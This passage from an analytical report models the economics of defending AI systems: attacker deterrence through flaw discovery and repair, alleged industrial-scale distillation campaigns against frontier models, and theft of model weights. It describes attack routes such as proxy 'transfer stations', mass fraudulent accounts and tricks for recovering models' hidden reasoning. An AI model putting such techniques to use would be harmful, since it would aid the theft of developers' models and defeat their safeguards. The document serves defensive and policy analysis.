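Suppose the support bot's owner loses 100 for each week of compromise. The two limits on κ are then 50 and 12.5.

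| Cost of one more unit of discovery | Best discovery rate | Chance of a successful attack | Spending | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0.25 | 75% | 0 | 75 |
| 25 | 1 | 50% | 18.75 | 50 |
| 10 | 4 | 0% | 37.50 | 0 |

At 25 per unit, full deterrence would cost 93.75, which is more than the company would lose by doing nothing. The condition for deterrence also depends on whose losses *L* includes. If most of the harm falls on customers and the company doesn't have to compensate them, it will buy less protection than would be worthwhile for everyone combined.

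In this version of the model, the best discovery rate changes gradually as κ changes. In Ebel and Mitra's model, by contrast, a slight difference in the system's initial vulnerability can make the defender's best level of spending jump. A company should therefore be wary of relying heavily on a budget calculated from one model.

### Finding flaws or repairing faster

Because the threshold depends on the product of *m* and μ, a company can reach it by finding flaws sooner, repairing successful attacks faster, or both. Let η be the cost of raising the repair rate by one unit. If the cheapest way to deter the attacker combines the two, κ*m* equals ημ, so the rate that costs less to raise is set higher.

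When deterrence is too expensive, faster repair still shortens the attacks that succeed. Majumdar and Chavan solved the game numerically for 25,921 combinations of κ and η between 0.125 and 16, with *v* = 4, *L* = 8, *r* = 1, *c* = 1 and existing discovery and repair rates of 1. The defender should deter the attacker if κ is at most 1 or η is at most 0.25, and should buy nothing if κ is at least 2 and η is at least 6. At κ = 1.5 and η = 2, it should raise both rates. The chance of a successful attack then falls from a half to a third, and the expected time under compromise falls by more, from 0.5 to 0.204.

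A second experiment varied the attacker's costs and compared a defender that could buy both discovery and repair with one that could buy only discovery. At *c* = 0.25, the attacker succeeded 58% of the time against either defender, but the expected time under compromise was 0.25 for the defender with both options and 0.58 for the other. A company that counted only breaches would have seen no benefit from its spending on repair. Both defenders deterred the attacker at *c* = 0.6, at a cost of 2.58 with both options and 3.40 with discovery alone.

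Majumdar and Chavan also simulated the race. With investment in both capabilities, attacks succeeded 33.4% of the time, against a predicted 33.3%. Because the simulation drew its waiting times from the model, this match confirms their algebra but is not evidence about real attackers. They describe the parameters as illustrative, not fitted to data on attacks.

### Choosing between two systems

To compare systems, one can substitute the attacker's best effort into its expected return. Majumdar and Chavan do not take this step, but the result follows from their formulas. Write *s* for √(*m*μ*c*/(*vr*)). The attacker succeeds with probability 1 − *s*, so it earns (*v*/μ)(1 − *s*) before costs. Its effort costs (*v*/μ)(*s* − *s*²). The difference is the attractiveness of the system:

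(*v*/μ)(1 − √(*m*μ*c*/(*vr*)))²

Attractiveness is zero at or above the threshold. We can add a payments agent that is worth three times as much to the attacker per week as the support bot, keeping *r* = 1 and *c* = 25 for both.

| | Support bot | Payments agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value per week, *v* | 100 | 300 |
| Repair rate, μ | 1 | 3 |
| Discovery rate, *m* | 0.25 | 3 |
| *m*μ, and the threshold it must reach | 0.25, 4 | 9, 12 |
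| Chance of a successful attack | 75% | 13% |
| Attractiveness | 56.25 | 1.8 |

The payments agent is more valuable, but the support bot is about 31 times as attractive to an attacker. The company repairs the payments agent three times as fast, which cancels its higher value, so a successful attack on either system earns 100 and the difference in attractiveness comes from discovery.

Raising the support bot's discovery rate, *m*, to 4 deters attacks on it but leaves the payments agent as the target. The attacker switches as soon as the bot's *m* passes 3, when the bot's attractiveness drops below 1.8. Going from 3 to 4 achieves nothing unless the payments agent improves as well, and the attacker gives up only when both systems have an *m* of 4. If the systems belong to different companies, the bot's owner may not care that the attacker moves to the payments agent.

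If one company owns both and its testers can work on either, the rule of equal returns from the three-service example applies. The two discovery rates add up to 3.25, and splitting that total evenly would cut the attacker's best return from 56.25 to 13.1.

Faster repair reduces attractiveness more than the same proportional improvement in discovery. Doubling *m* on the support bot lowers its attractiveness to 41.8, while doubling μ lowers it to 20.9. Both changes reduce the attacker's chance of success equally, but faster repair also halves what each success is worth.

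The comparison assumes that an attacker can pursue only one system. The model does not limit an attacker's total effort, however, and an attacker with enough people would attack both systems for a combined return of 58.

### Whether the attacker can see the protection

Protection deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. Suppose the company secretly raises the support bot's discovery rate to 4, and the attacker still believes it is 0.25. The attacker buys 0.75 units of effort and loses about 3 on average. The company also suffers, because the attack succeeds 16% of the time and would not have happened if the attacker had known the true rate. A company that has reached the threshold therefore has good reason to publicise how quickly it finds and fixes flaws.

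Experiments with image classifiers seem to suggest the opposite. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on 181 models, about half of which had defences against altered images. The attacker prepares each image on a substitute model and then uses it on the real one. Against a defended model, images prepared on a defended substitute did up to 3.2 times as much damage as those prepared on an undefended one, so it helps the attacker to know whether the target is defended.

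However, the advantage was small. Fenaux and colleagues compared an attacker that knew whether the target was defended with one that had to choose at the same time as the defender. Averaged over the nine attacks, the informed attacker reduced the target's accuracy by an extra 0.46 percentage points on one set of images and 0.33 on another. Their attacker also can't choose to stay away, so the experiment doesn't measure the main benefit of being open. A company could publish its repair times while keeping its methods secret.

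### When finding is faster than fixing

The rate *m* counts a flaw only once the defender has fixed it, and fixing flaws now often takes longer than finding them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports the company's progress in using its Claude Mythos Preview model to search for software flaws. It estimates that Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers by May 2026. The maintainers had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

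Those figures come from Anthropic, which notes that many of the reports were recent. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. The flaws were also in ordinary software, often maintained by volunteers. Companies fixing their own code were quicker. By Anthropic's count, they patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using another of its models. An AI developer repairing its own product is probably closer to these companies' situation.

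When fixing flaws is slow, a better search tool can favor the attacker even if both sides have it. Suppose the support bot's discovery rate of 0.25 reflects three weeks to find a flaw and one week to fix it, and a new tool makes both sides ten times faster at finding flaws. The defender now needs 1.3 weeks to find and fix a flaw instead of four, so *m* rises to 0.77, about three times its old value. But *r* rises tenfold, and so does the threshold, from 4 to 40. If the total time to find and fix a flaw is still roughly exponentially distributed, the bot's attractiveness rises from 56 to 74.

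The model also lets a company buy discovery and repair separately, although the same engineers may do both. At OpenSSL, which maintains widely used encryption software, the security team received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. By its account in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, only 43 of just over 400 vulnerability reports in a year led to a published vulnerability, but engineers had to examine the rest too. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source bug-reward programme on 1 October 2026 after a surge in invalid reports. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, more discovery never makes the system less safe, but in practice it could if sorting through reports delays urgent repairs.

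The model also assumes that repairs work. If one in five repairs fails, both rates fall by a fifth and their product falls by 36%. A support bot with *m* = 4 would then be worth attacking again, with an attractiveness of 5. Repairs also have to last. Majumdar and Chavan cite research in which further training weakened a model's earlier safety training. They propose checking every update against a growing list of known attacks. The checks would also include harmless requests that the system must still accept, so that an update can't pass by blocking everything.

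Rushing repairs may itself cause outages. In *Bugmageddon?*, Hendrix and Faler (2026) list outages in one week of November 2026 at organizations including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, and connect them to rushed patches. The connection is only a suggestion so far, but a company that repaired its AI services faster by testing the repairs less would face the same risk.

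### Uneven waits, several flaws and running costs

As long as the attacker's search time is exponential, the return on its first bit of effort depends only on the average time the defender takes, so the threshold is the same for a defender that fixes flaws on a fixed schedule with the same average. Below the threshold, a fixed schedule does change how attractive the system is. If the defender of the payments agent always took exactly a third of a week, the attacker's return would be 3.4 instead of 1.8.

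An average can be misleading, though, if testers have blind spots. A discovery rate of 4 per week means that testers take an average of a quarter of a week to find a flaw. If one flaw in ten took 25 weeks to find, the average would be 2.7 weeks, about eleven times too long to deter attacks on the support bot. The company might not notice, because it would still fix nine flaws out of ten as quickly as before.

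Real systems also have more than one flaw at a time. Suppose the same search can turn up any of ten equally useful flaws, and the defender finds each at rate *m*. The attacker's first bit of effort is then worth ten times as much, and the threshold rises tenfold.

Attackers' and defenders' searches for flaws may not be independent. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. If attackers use those tools too, both sides may find a flaw at about the same time, and the outcome will depend on how fast the defender can fix it.

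The timing of the attacker's costs may matter most. Majumdar and Chavan's attacker pays for its whole search in advance. Suppose instead that it rents computing power by the week, at a cost of *c* per unit of effort, and stops once it finds the flaw or the defender fixes it. Its expected return is then *a*(*vr*/μ − *c*)/(*ra* + *m*), which is positive whenever *vr*/μ exceeds *c*, however large *m* is. Better testing would therefore reduce the attacker's profit but could not eliminate it unless the attacker also had start-up costs to recover. Faster repair could eliminate it even without those costs. This is an extreme case, since an attacker will often not know that the defender has fixed the flaw it is looking for. Still, a company should find out how its attackers pay for their searches before relying on testing to deter them.

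### Blocking each attack and blocking all of them

Majumdar and Chavan also ask whether testing and repair can ever leave a system with no working attacks. Suppose there are *N* possible attacks, each round of testing finds any given unresolved attack with probability at least ε, and repairs work and last. The chance that any attack still works after *t* rounds is then at most *N*(1 − ε)^*t*. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, about 990 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of having blocked them all.

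Testing and repair finish much sooner when each repair blocks a whole family of similar attacks. If each round tries one of 1,000 possible attacks at random and a repair blocks only that attack, blocking all 1,000 takes about 7,485 rounds on average. The average drops to about 29 rounds if the attacks form ten families of 100 and each repair blocks a whole family.

These results hold only if the list of attacks is fixed, but new attacks become possible when a developer lets a model handle longer conversations or use new tools. Suppose the list is endless and the defender blocks the next attack on it each week. Every attack eventually stops working, but some attack still works in any given week. In week 50, for example, the defender has blocked attack 50 but not attack 51. Majumdar and Chavan therefore distinguish eventual protection against each attack from complete protection at any one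 time, which matters because an attacker needs only one attack that currently works.

OpenAI describes the content where its Atlas browser agent may encounter malicious instructions as "effectively unbounded", so the endless list describes Atlas better. Deterrence is still possible, because it requires only that searching for the next flaw costs the attacker more than it earns. A system that stays below the threshold faces the same risk with every new flaw. For the payments agent, a 13% chance of a successful attack on one flaw becomes a 76% chance of at least one success over ten, if the attacker searches equally hard each time.

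## Distillation campaigns against frontier models

The support bot's owner had little reason to mind if hardening the bot sent the attacker to another company's payments agent. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models available, likewise have little reason to mind if their defenses against distillation send attackers to another developer. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and here the attacker does it without the owner's permission. The attacker sends the model a great many requests and trains on the answers, so it doesn't need to copy the model itself. Several developers have models worth imitating, and each decides for itself how difficult to make distillation.

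### What three US agencies allege

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say the campaigns involved billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) over millions of exchanges.

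According to the agencies, the companies reach the models by several routes. They send some requests through the developers' own APIs, which let programs query a model, and others through cloud providers or through aggregators that resell many models and hide details about the customer. They also use a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of engineers to share. When a developer blocks one route, software automatically switches to another.

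The agencies also claim that the companies try to take the best capabilities of each American model. The models they name, with the details for Z.AI coming from CyberInsider, belong to these families:

| Company | Claude (Anthropic) | GPT (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Grok (xAI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MiniMax | Yes | – | Yes | – |
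| Alibaba | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| StepFun | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Z.AI | Yes | Yes | – | – |

Only DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly drew on all four families, so the claim about "each" model is too broad for the other companies. But none of the six relied on only one developer.

### The developers' own figures

In February, Anthropic had similarly accused three of the companies, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It based this on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. In September it accused seven companies. The table combines the February figures with those in unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), a Hong Kong news report on the September accusations.

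| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Z.AI | – | Over 3.4 million, June–July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, March–April |
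| SenseTime | – | No figure |

Alibaba accounts for about four fifths of the September total. Its traffic came from more than 3,500 accounts and peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what an attacker gained. Alibaba allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning, which is valuable training data, by adding an instruction to every request. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers, so much of what they collected depended on what those customers asked. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of Claude's conversations from data vendors, which might leave no suspicious traffic.

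OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a smaller operation in July. The operators wanted the models' hidden reasoning, which a model produces before its answer and OpenAI withholds from customers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. OpenAI believes that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but it is not sure that all the operators were one actor. It did not say how many attempts succeeded.

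### Denials and gaps in the evidence

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the advisory, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was a product of distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' accusations baseless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry is right that American companies use distillation. When Elon Musk was asked in court whether xAI had trained Grok on OpenAI's models, he answered "Partly." The dispute is mainly about permission, false accounts and scale.

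No court has confirmed the accusations (Bénin Web TV, 2026). Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, which consists of the developers' logs and government intelligence. The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic, for example, sells a competing product and has cited the campaigns as a reason to keep restricting chip exports to China.

Much about the accusation over Kimi K3 is still uncertain. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced generally available model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence when the White House made the same claim in July. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood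 Research, an AI safety organisation, in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included Claude's outputs, but it does not show how Moonshot obtained them.

Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), mentions only one distillation case that involved Fable or the company's Mythos class of models. Based on unwire.hk's summary, that case appears to be Z.AI's. Anthropic chose which cases to include, so the report does not contradict the agencies, but their best-known accusation has less public evidence behind it than one might expect.

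The agencies list GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, even though they date R1 to early 2025. They may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but they do not say so.

### One source or several

Despite these gaps, the case raises the question of how many targets the attacker wants, which the earlier games did not. Suppose two labs' models are worth 10 and 8 to an attacker. Distilling them costs the attacker 4 and 3 in friction, which is the expense of creating false accounts, paying proxies and replacing accounts that the lab bans. Subtracting friction from value gives the models an attractiveness of 6 and 5.

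If the attacker needs only one good source, the models are substitutes, and the attacker chooses the first. When the first lab raises its friction to 6, its model's attractiveness falls to 4 and the attacker moves to the second lab. This displacement protects the first lab but makes the second a target, and it reduces the attacker's return only from 6 to 5.

If the attacker instead wants both models, and their values add up, it distils both models even after the first lab adds friction, but its total return falls from 11 to 9. The second lab is no worse off. The first lab has paid for more friction without stopping the attack, and would have to raise its friction to 10 to stop it.

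| | Friction of 4 and 3 | Friction of 6 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One source is enough | First lab, return of 6 | Second lab, return of 5 |
| The attacker wants both | Both labs, return of 11 | Both labs, return of 9 |

Real cases will often fall in between, because an attacker can learn some of the same things from either model. If the overlap is worth *o*, the two models together are worth 18 − *o*. When *o* is above 5, the attacker distills one model at a time, and the extra friction makes it switch from the first lab to the second. When *o* is below 4, it distills both models before and after the friction is added. When *o* is between 4 and 5, it starts with both and then drops the first. The friction therefore pushes the attacker to a lab it had left alone only if the overlap is more than five eighths of the second model's value.

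The models could also be complements, worth more together than separately. Suppose the second model is worth only 2 alone, but the pair is still worth 18. The attacker would never distil the second model alone, because its friction of 3 exceeds that value. If the first lab raised its friction above 15, the attacker would distil neither model, and the second lab would be safe without spending anything.

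### Which version fits the campaigns

The agencies describe both substitution and collection from several sources, but the substitution they describe is between routes to the same model. Suppose that the friction of distilling the first lab's model is 4 through a transfer station, 5 through a cloud provider and 7 through the lab's own API. The attacker uses the route with the least friction, so the lab's overall friction is 4. Shutting down the transfer station raises it only to 5, and adding security to the API doesn't raise it at all, even though the API is the route the lab controls best.

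Replacing accounts also seems easy. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

Attackers have also switched between models. Z.AI allegedly first targeted Claude Fable's ability to carry out cyberattacks, then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 after Anthropic strengthened Fable's protections. In the February disclosure, Anthropic reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Both moves were between Anthropic models, however, and a developer cannot tell from its own logs whether an attacker it blocked has moved to a rival's models.

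All six companies allegedly used at least two developers' models, which suggests that the attackers want several sources. But the lists of models cover up to two years, so a company that used one source at a time and switched whenever it met resistance would eventually have the same list.

Moonshot's activity in July 2026 is better evidence. Anthropic's count of Moonshot's exchanges with Claude covers May to July, and OpenAI linked people at Moonshot to a campaign that took place in July. If both attributions are right, Moonshot was collecting from both developers in the same period.

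On balance, the version in which the attacker wants both fits the largest campaigns better. Substitution may still matter in the short run, because an attacker who wants every leading model over a year may have to choose between them in a given week. MiniMax redirected existing traffic, which suggests that its accounts or money were limited.

### When separate labs spend too much

Suppose that one source is enough, that each unit of extra friction costs a lab 1, and that a lab loses 3 if the attacker distils its model. Starting from friction of 4 and 3, the labs respond to each other like this:

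1. The first lab spends just over 1, and the attacker moves to the second lab.
2. The second lab spends a very small amount, and the attacker moves back. The labs go on outbidding each other in this way.
3. Once the second lab has spent 2, the first would have to spend more than 3 to avoid a loss of 3. It gives up and cuts its extra spending to zero.
4. The second lab no longer needs its extra friction, so it cuts its spending too, and the race begins again.

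No pair of fixed budgets is stable, but there is an equilibrium if the labs choose their budgets at random and the attacker then sees the results. On average the first lab spends 1.33 and the second 0.67, and the attacker still distils one of the models. Their combined cost is 5, compared with 3 if they had agreed to spend nothing extra. Deterring the attacker from both would cost 11. The waste increases with the number of labs. With five equally attractive labs, each expects to lose 3 through spending and distillation together, for a total of 15, even though the attacker distils only one model.

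Research on security games with several defenders finds similar problems, though it is not about AI. *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* (Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, 2018) studies defenders who schedule their own resources and may value the same targets differently. It shows that an exact equilibrium may not exist, and that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for every large case. Under mild assumptions, however, an approximate equilibrium always exists, in which no defender could gain more than a very small amount by changing its plan.

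In *Multidefender Security Games* (2017), Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik model attacks whose damage can spread from one target to others. They find that independent defenders may invest too much or too little, depending on how the targets are connected and how easily damage spreads. They also find that the usual assumption that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour can cause under-investment when there are several defenders. If two labs have equally attractive models and both rely on this assumption, each expects the attacker to choose the other, even though the attacker will choose one of them.

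In *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games* (2015), Lou and Vorobeychik had earlier measured how much defenders lose by not coordinating. In their simpler models, this loss grows in proportion to the number of defenders, as it does with the equally attractive labs above. In a more general model, it usually levels off.

### When they spend too little, and what they share

If the attacker wants both models, friction at one lab does not send the attacker to the other, so the labs do not race to add more of it. But each lab may do too little because it ignores the benefits to others. Suppose a transfer station sells access to both models, and tracing and closing it would cost 3 and save each lab 2. Neither lab would do it alone, even though the total saving of 4 exceeds the cost.

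Some of the harm also falls outside the industry. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on another model's harmless coding answers may learn skills useful for cyberattacks without the original's safeguards. A lab that considers only its own lost revenue will spend too little to prevent this, and diverting the attacker to a rival does not prevent it.

The effect of information sharing depends even more on which version is right. Suppose the first lab tells the second how it raised its friction by 2. Friction is now 6 at the first lab and 5 at the second, and attractiveness is 4 and 3 respectively. If one source is enough, the attacker returns to the first lab, which would have been better off keeping its method secret. If the attacker wants both, sharing doesn't harm the first lab and cuts the attacker's total return from 9 to 7.

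In April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange data about attempts to copy their models, according to The Insider. This is mild evidence that they are not very worried about attracting attackers displaced from other labs. However, they could share details of suspicious accounts while keeping their best defences to themselves.

Finding and reporting one shared weakness made distillation harder at several labs at once. Researchers found that they could take a frontier model's encrypted reasoning and have a weaker model from the same developer write it out in plain text. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and told the developers. Tom's Hardware reports that the same attacks no longer worked afterwards.

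OpenAI has since reported that the average success rate of attempts to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures come from OpenAI's own test, and an attacker can still collect ordinary answers.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. If the first lab in the example did this, and its altered answers were worth only 8 to the attacker, an attacker that didn't notice would still expect a return of 6. It would stay with the first lab and get a return of only 4. If it noticed, it would move to the second lab. Secrecy therefore prevents displacement here, although it was a mistake when the aim was to deter an attack. The alterations may not stay secret, because the agencies report that the companies already check answers for such countermeasures. A lab that suspects the wrong customer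 also gives a legitimate user worse answers.

### An attacker that learns from every target

An attacker with many targets can use what it learns from one against the next. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot allegedly saved encrypted records of Claude's reasoning and had Claude turn them back into text in a new session. The operators in OpenAI's July case tried something similar.

Li and Liao (2025), in *Does AI Benefit Cyberattackers More?*, simulate this advantage for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One attacker faces nine organisations whose data are worth 100 to 900. Each attack costs a fifth of the value of the target's data. The simulation runs for 100 rounds, and each round works like this:

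1. The attacker ranks the targets by expected profit, using its past results, and attacks as many profitable ones as it can afford.
2. An attack succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−*A*/*D*), where *A* and *D* are the levels of the attacker's and the target's AI. If the levels are equal, this is 63%.
3. The attacker raises its ransom demand by 10% if the victim paid last time and lowers it by 10% if the victim refused.
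4. Both sides' AI improves. The attacker learns from its record against all the targets, while each target learns only from its own dealings with the attacker.

In the run that Li and Liao present, the attacker's funds grow, with some dips. The attacker stays ahead of two targets throughout and overtakes four that were ahead at first. Two others gain a lasting lead, and the profit from attacking them eventually falls. Li and Liao conclude that AI is likely to benefit attackers more, and suggest that this is because of the difference in learning.

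However, these results depend heavily on values that Li and Liao assumed rather than estimated from data. Once the ransom approaches the full value of the data, an attack is profitable whenever its chance of success exceeds 20%. A target's AI would have to be about 4.5 times as advanced as the attacker's to push the chance below that, so the attacker would make money even if neither side learned anything. Li and Liao report the same general patterns in other runs, but they did not test what would happen if the targets pooled their experience, which is the comparison that matters most for information sharing.

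The simulation also differs from distillation in that every gain to the attacker is an equal loss to a victim, whereas a lab still has its model after someone distills it. But it suggests how displacement might change over time. Attacking all nine targets once costs 900, and the attacker starts with 500. At first it has to choose, so if one target becomes less profitable, it can attack another instead. Once its funds exceed 900, it can attack every profitable target, and hardening one no longer affects the others.

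## Theft of model weights

An attacker that copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, has the model itself, whereas distillation takes many requests and produces only an imitation. The attacker can then run the model on its own computers, where the developer cannot cut off its access, monitor its use or get the model back.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, argues that weights deserve separate attention because a thief who obtains them avoids the cost of training the model. Training a frontier model takes large amounts of computing power and data, as well as better algorithms. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which it may be able to infer from the weights, and the computing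 power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Weights are also easier to guard than most of a lab's secrets, because they take up terabytes and most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the whole file. An engineer can take a better training method out of the lab just by remembering it. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), stolen weights are useful immediately, while a stolen method can improve several generations of models, but only for someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

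### The value of a stolen lead

The value of stolen weights to a thief depends on how much better the stolen model is than the best model the thief already has, could build, or could get for free. If the thief could download an equally good model for free, the stolen weights would be worth nothing to it.

A simple model, worked out here for illustration, shows how quickly the value of stolen weights can shrink. It assumes that the best closed models improve by one point a month, that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are eight months behind, and that each point of lead over them earns the thief one unit of value a month. A model stolen on the day it is finished starts 8 points ahead. The lead falls by one point a month as open-weight models improve, and it is gone after eight months. The thief's total gain is the area of a triangle, 8 × 8/2 = 32. If the lag is ℓ months and the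 theft happens *s* months after the model is finished, the total is (ℓ − *s*)²/2.

| Lag of open-weight models | Value if stolen at once | Value if stolen three months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 72 | 40.5 |
| 8 months | 32 | 12.5 |
| 4 months | 8 | 0.5 |

Halving the lag cuts the value to a quarter, because the lead is half as large at the start and lasts half as long.

Slowing a theft can therefore be nearly as good as stopping it. If monitoring forced a thief to copy a two-terabyte file at a million bits per second to avoid notice, the copy would take about six months. With an eight-month lag, 94% of the value would be gone by then.

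The lag also differs between thieves. A criminal group may have only the free models, but a state whose own labs are three months behind would gain 4.5 from an immediate theft rather than 32. The state might make up some of the difference by running the stolen model on far more chips. A company that has already distilled the model successfully also has less to gain from stealing the original.

For a thief that can train its own models, training one instead of stealing it gets cheaper with time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model that cost $200 million to train would cost about $100 million after eight months and $50 million after sixteen, even if chips got no cheaper.

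Some capabilities, such as breaking encryption, could lose their value all at once rather than gradually. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the NSA warned in December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although its joint statement with other officials said that the risk was not immediate and widespread. If a stolen model could break an encryption method that free models could not, it would keep its full value until a free model could do the same or people stopped using the method. With an eight-month lag, a thief who stole the model three months late would then lose 37.5% of the value, compared with 61% in the gradual case. Changing the encryption method would not protect messages that an adversary had already collected.

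### Five levels of attacker and five levels of security

RAND sorts attacks into five categories by the resources and skills behind them, and defines a security level for each. Security level 3, for example, should withstand attacks up to category 3.

| Level | Attackers that security at this level should withstand |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
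| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, mostly states |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND compares the top category to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, spending years and up to $1 billion on a single operation. This is far beyond what companies normally plan for, and even the most advanced states rarely carry out such operations.

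Level 1 security consists of basic, off-the-shelf measures, while level 5 requires advanced network isolation. RAND said in 2024 that some of the measures needed against the most capable states were not yet feasible. It also listed steps that labs could take within a year but that were not yet widespread, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them.

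To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND identified 38 ways of getting closer to a lab's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and asked experts how feasible each was for each category of attacker. Eight were probably infeasible for attackers up to level 3 but feasible at level 4 or 5. An amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, compared with more than 80% for the most capable state.

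Those percentages are estimates of how likely a single operation against a company with only basic security is to bring the attacker closer to the weights, not necessarily to steal them. The experts agreed much more about attackers at levels 1 to 3 than about those at levels 4 and 5, so the estimates are least certain for state attackers, who worry the leading labs most.

### How secure the leading labs are

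In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. On this assessment, the companies can keep out most criminals but may not stop a sophisticated operation by a state such as China. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said that the labs could do much more and that someone should require them to. Gupta summarises the Financial Times report in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

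The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. According to the Greek news site Newsit, OpenAI replied that security was among its main priorities and that it had several layers of protection, some of which use AI. Anthropic said that it needed to invest more against advanced state threats and that companies and governments would have to work together.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, adds that Anthropic disputed how the report described the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. This claim comes from a small technology site and needs confirmation. If it is right, the reviewers could have rated Anthropic's security too high or too low. But Anthropic had already conceded in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against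 sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said it believed no leading developer had reached that standard.

A low rating does not mean that anyone has stolen the weights, as Newmoney's *Financial Times* points out. Few thefts are publicly known. RAND counts one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. In early 2023 hackers got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of how the company's technologies were designed, but apparently no algorithms or training data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. Researchers at the consultancy Gladstone AI had heard of one attack on a major American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report* on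 their 2025 study.

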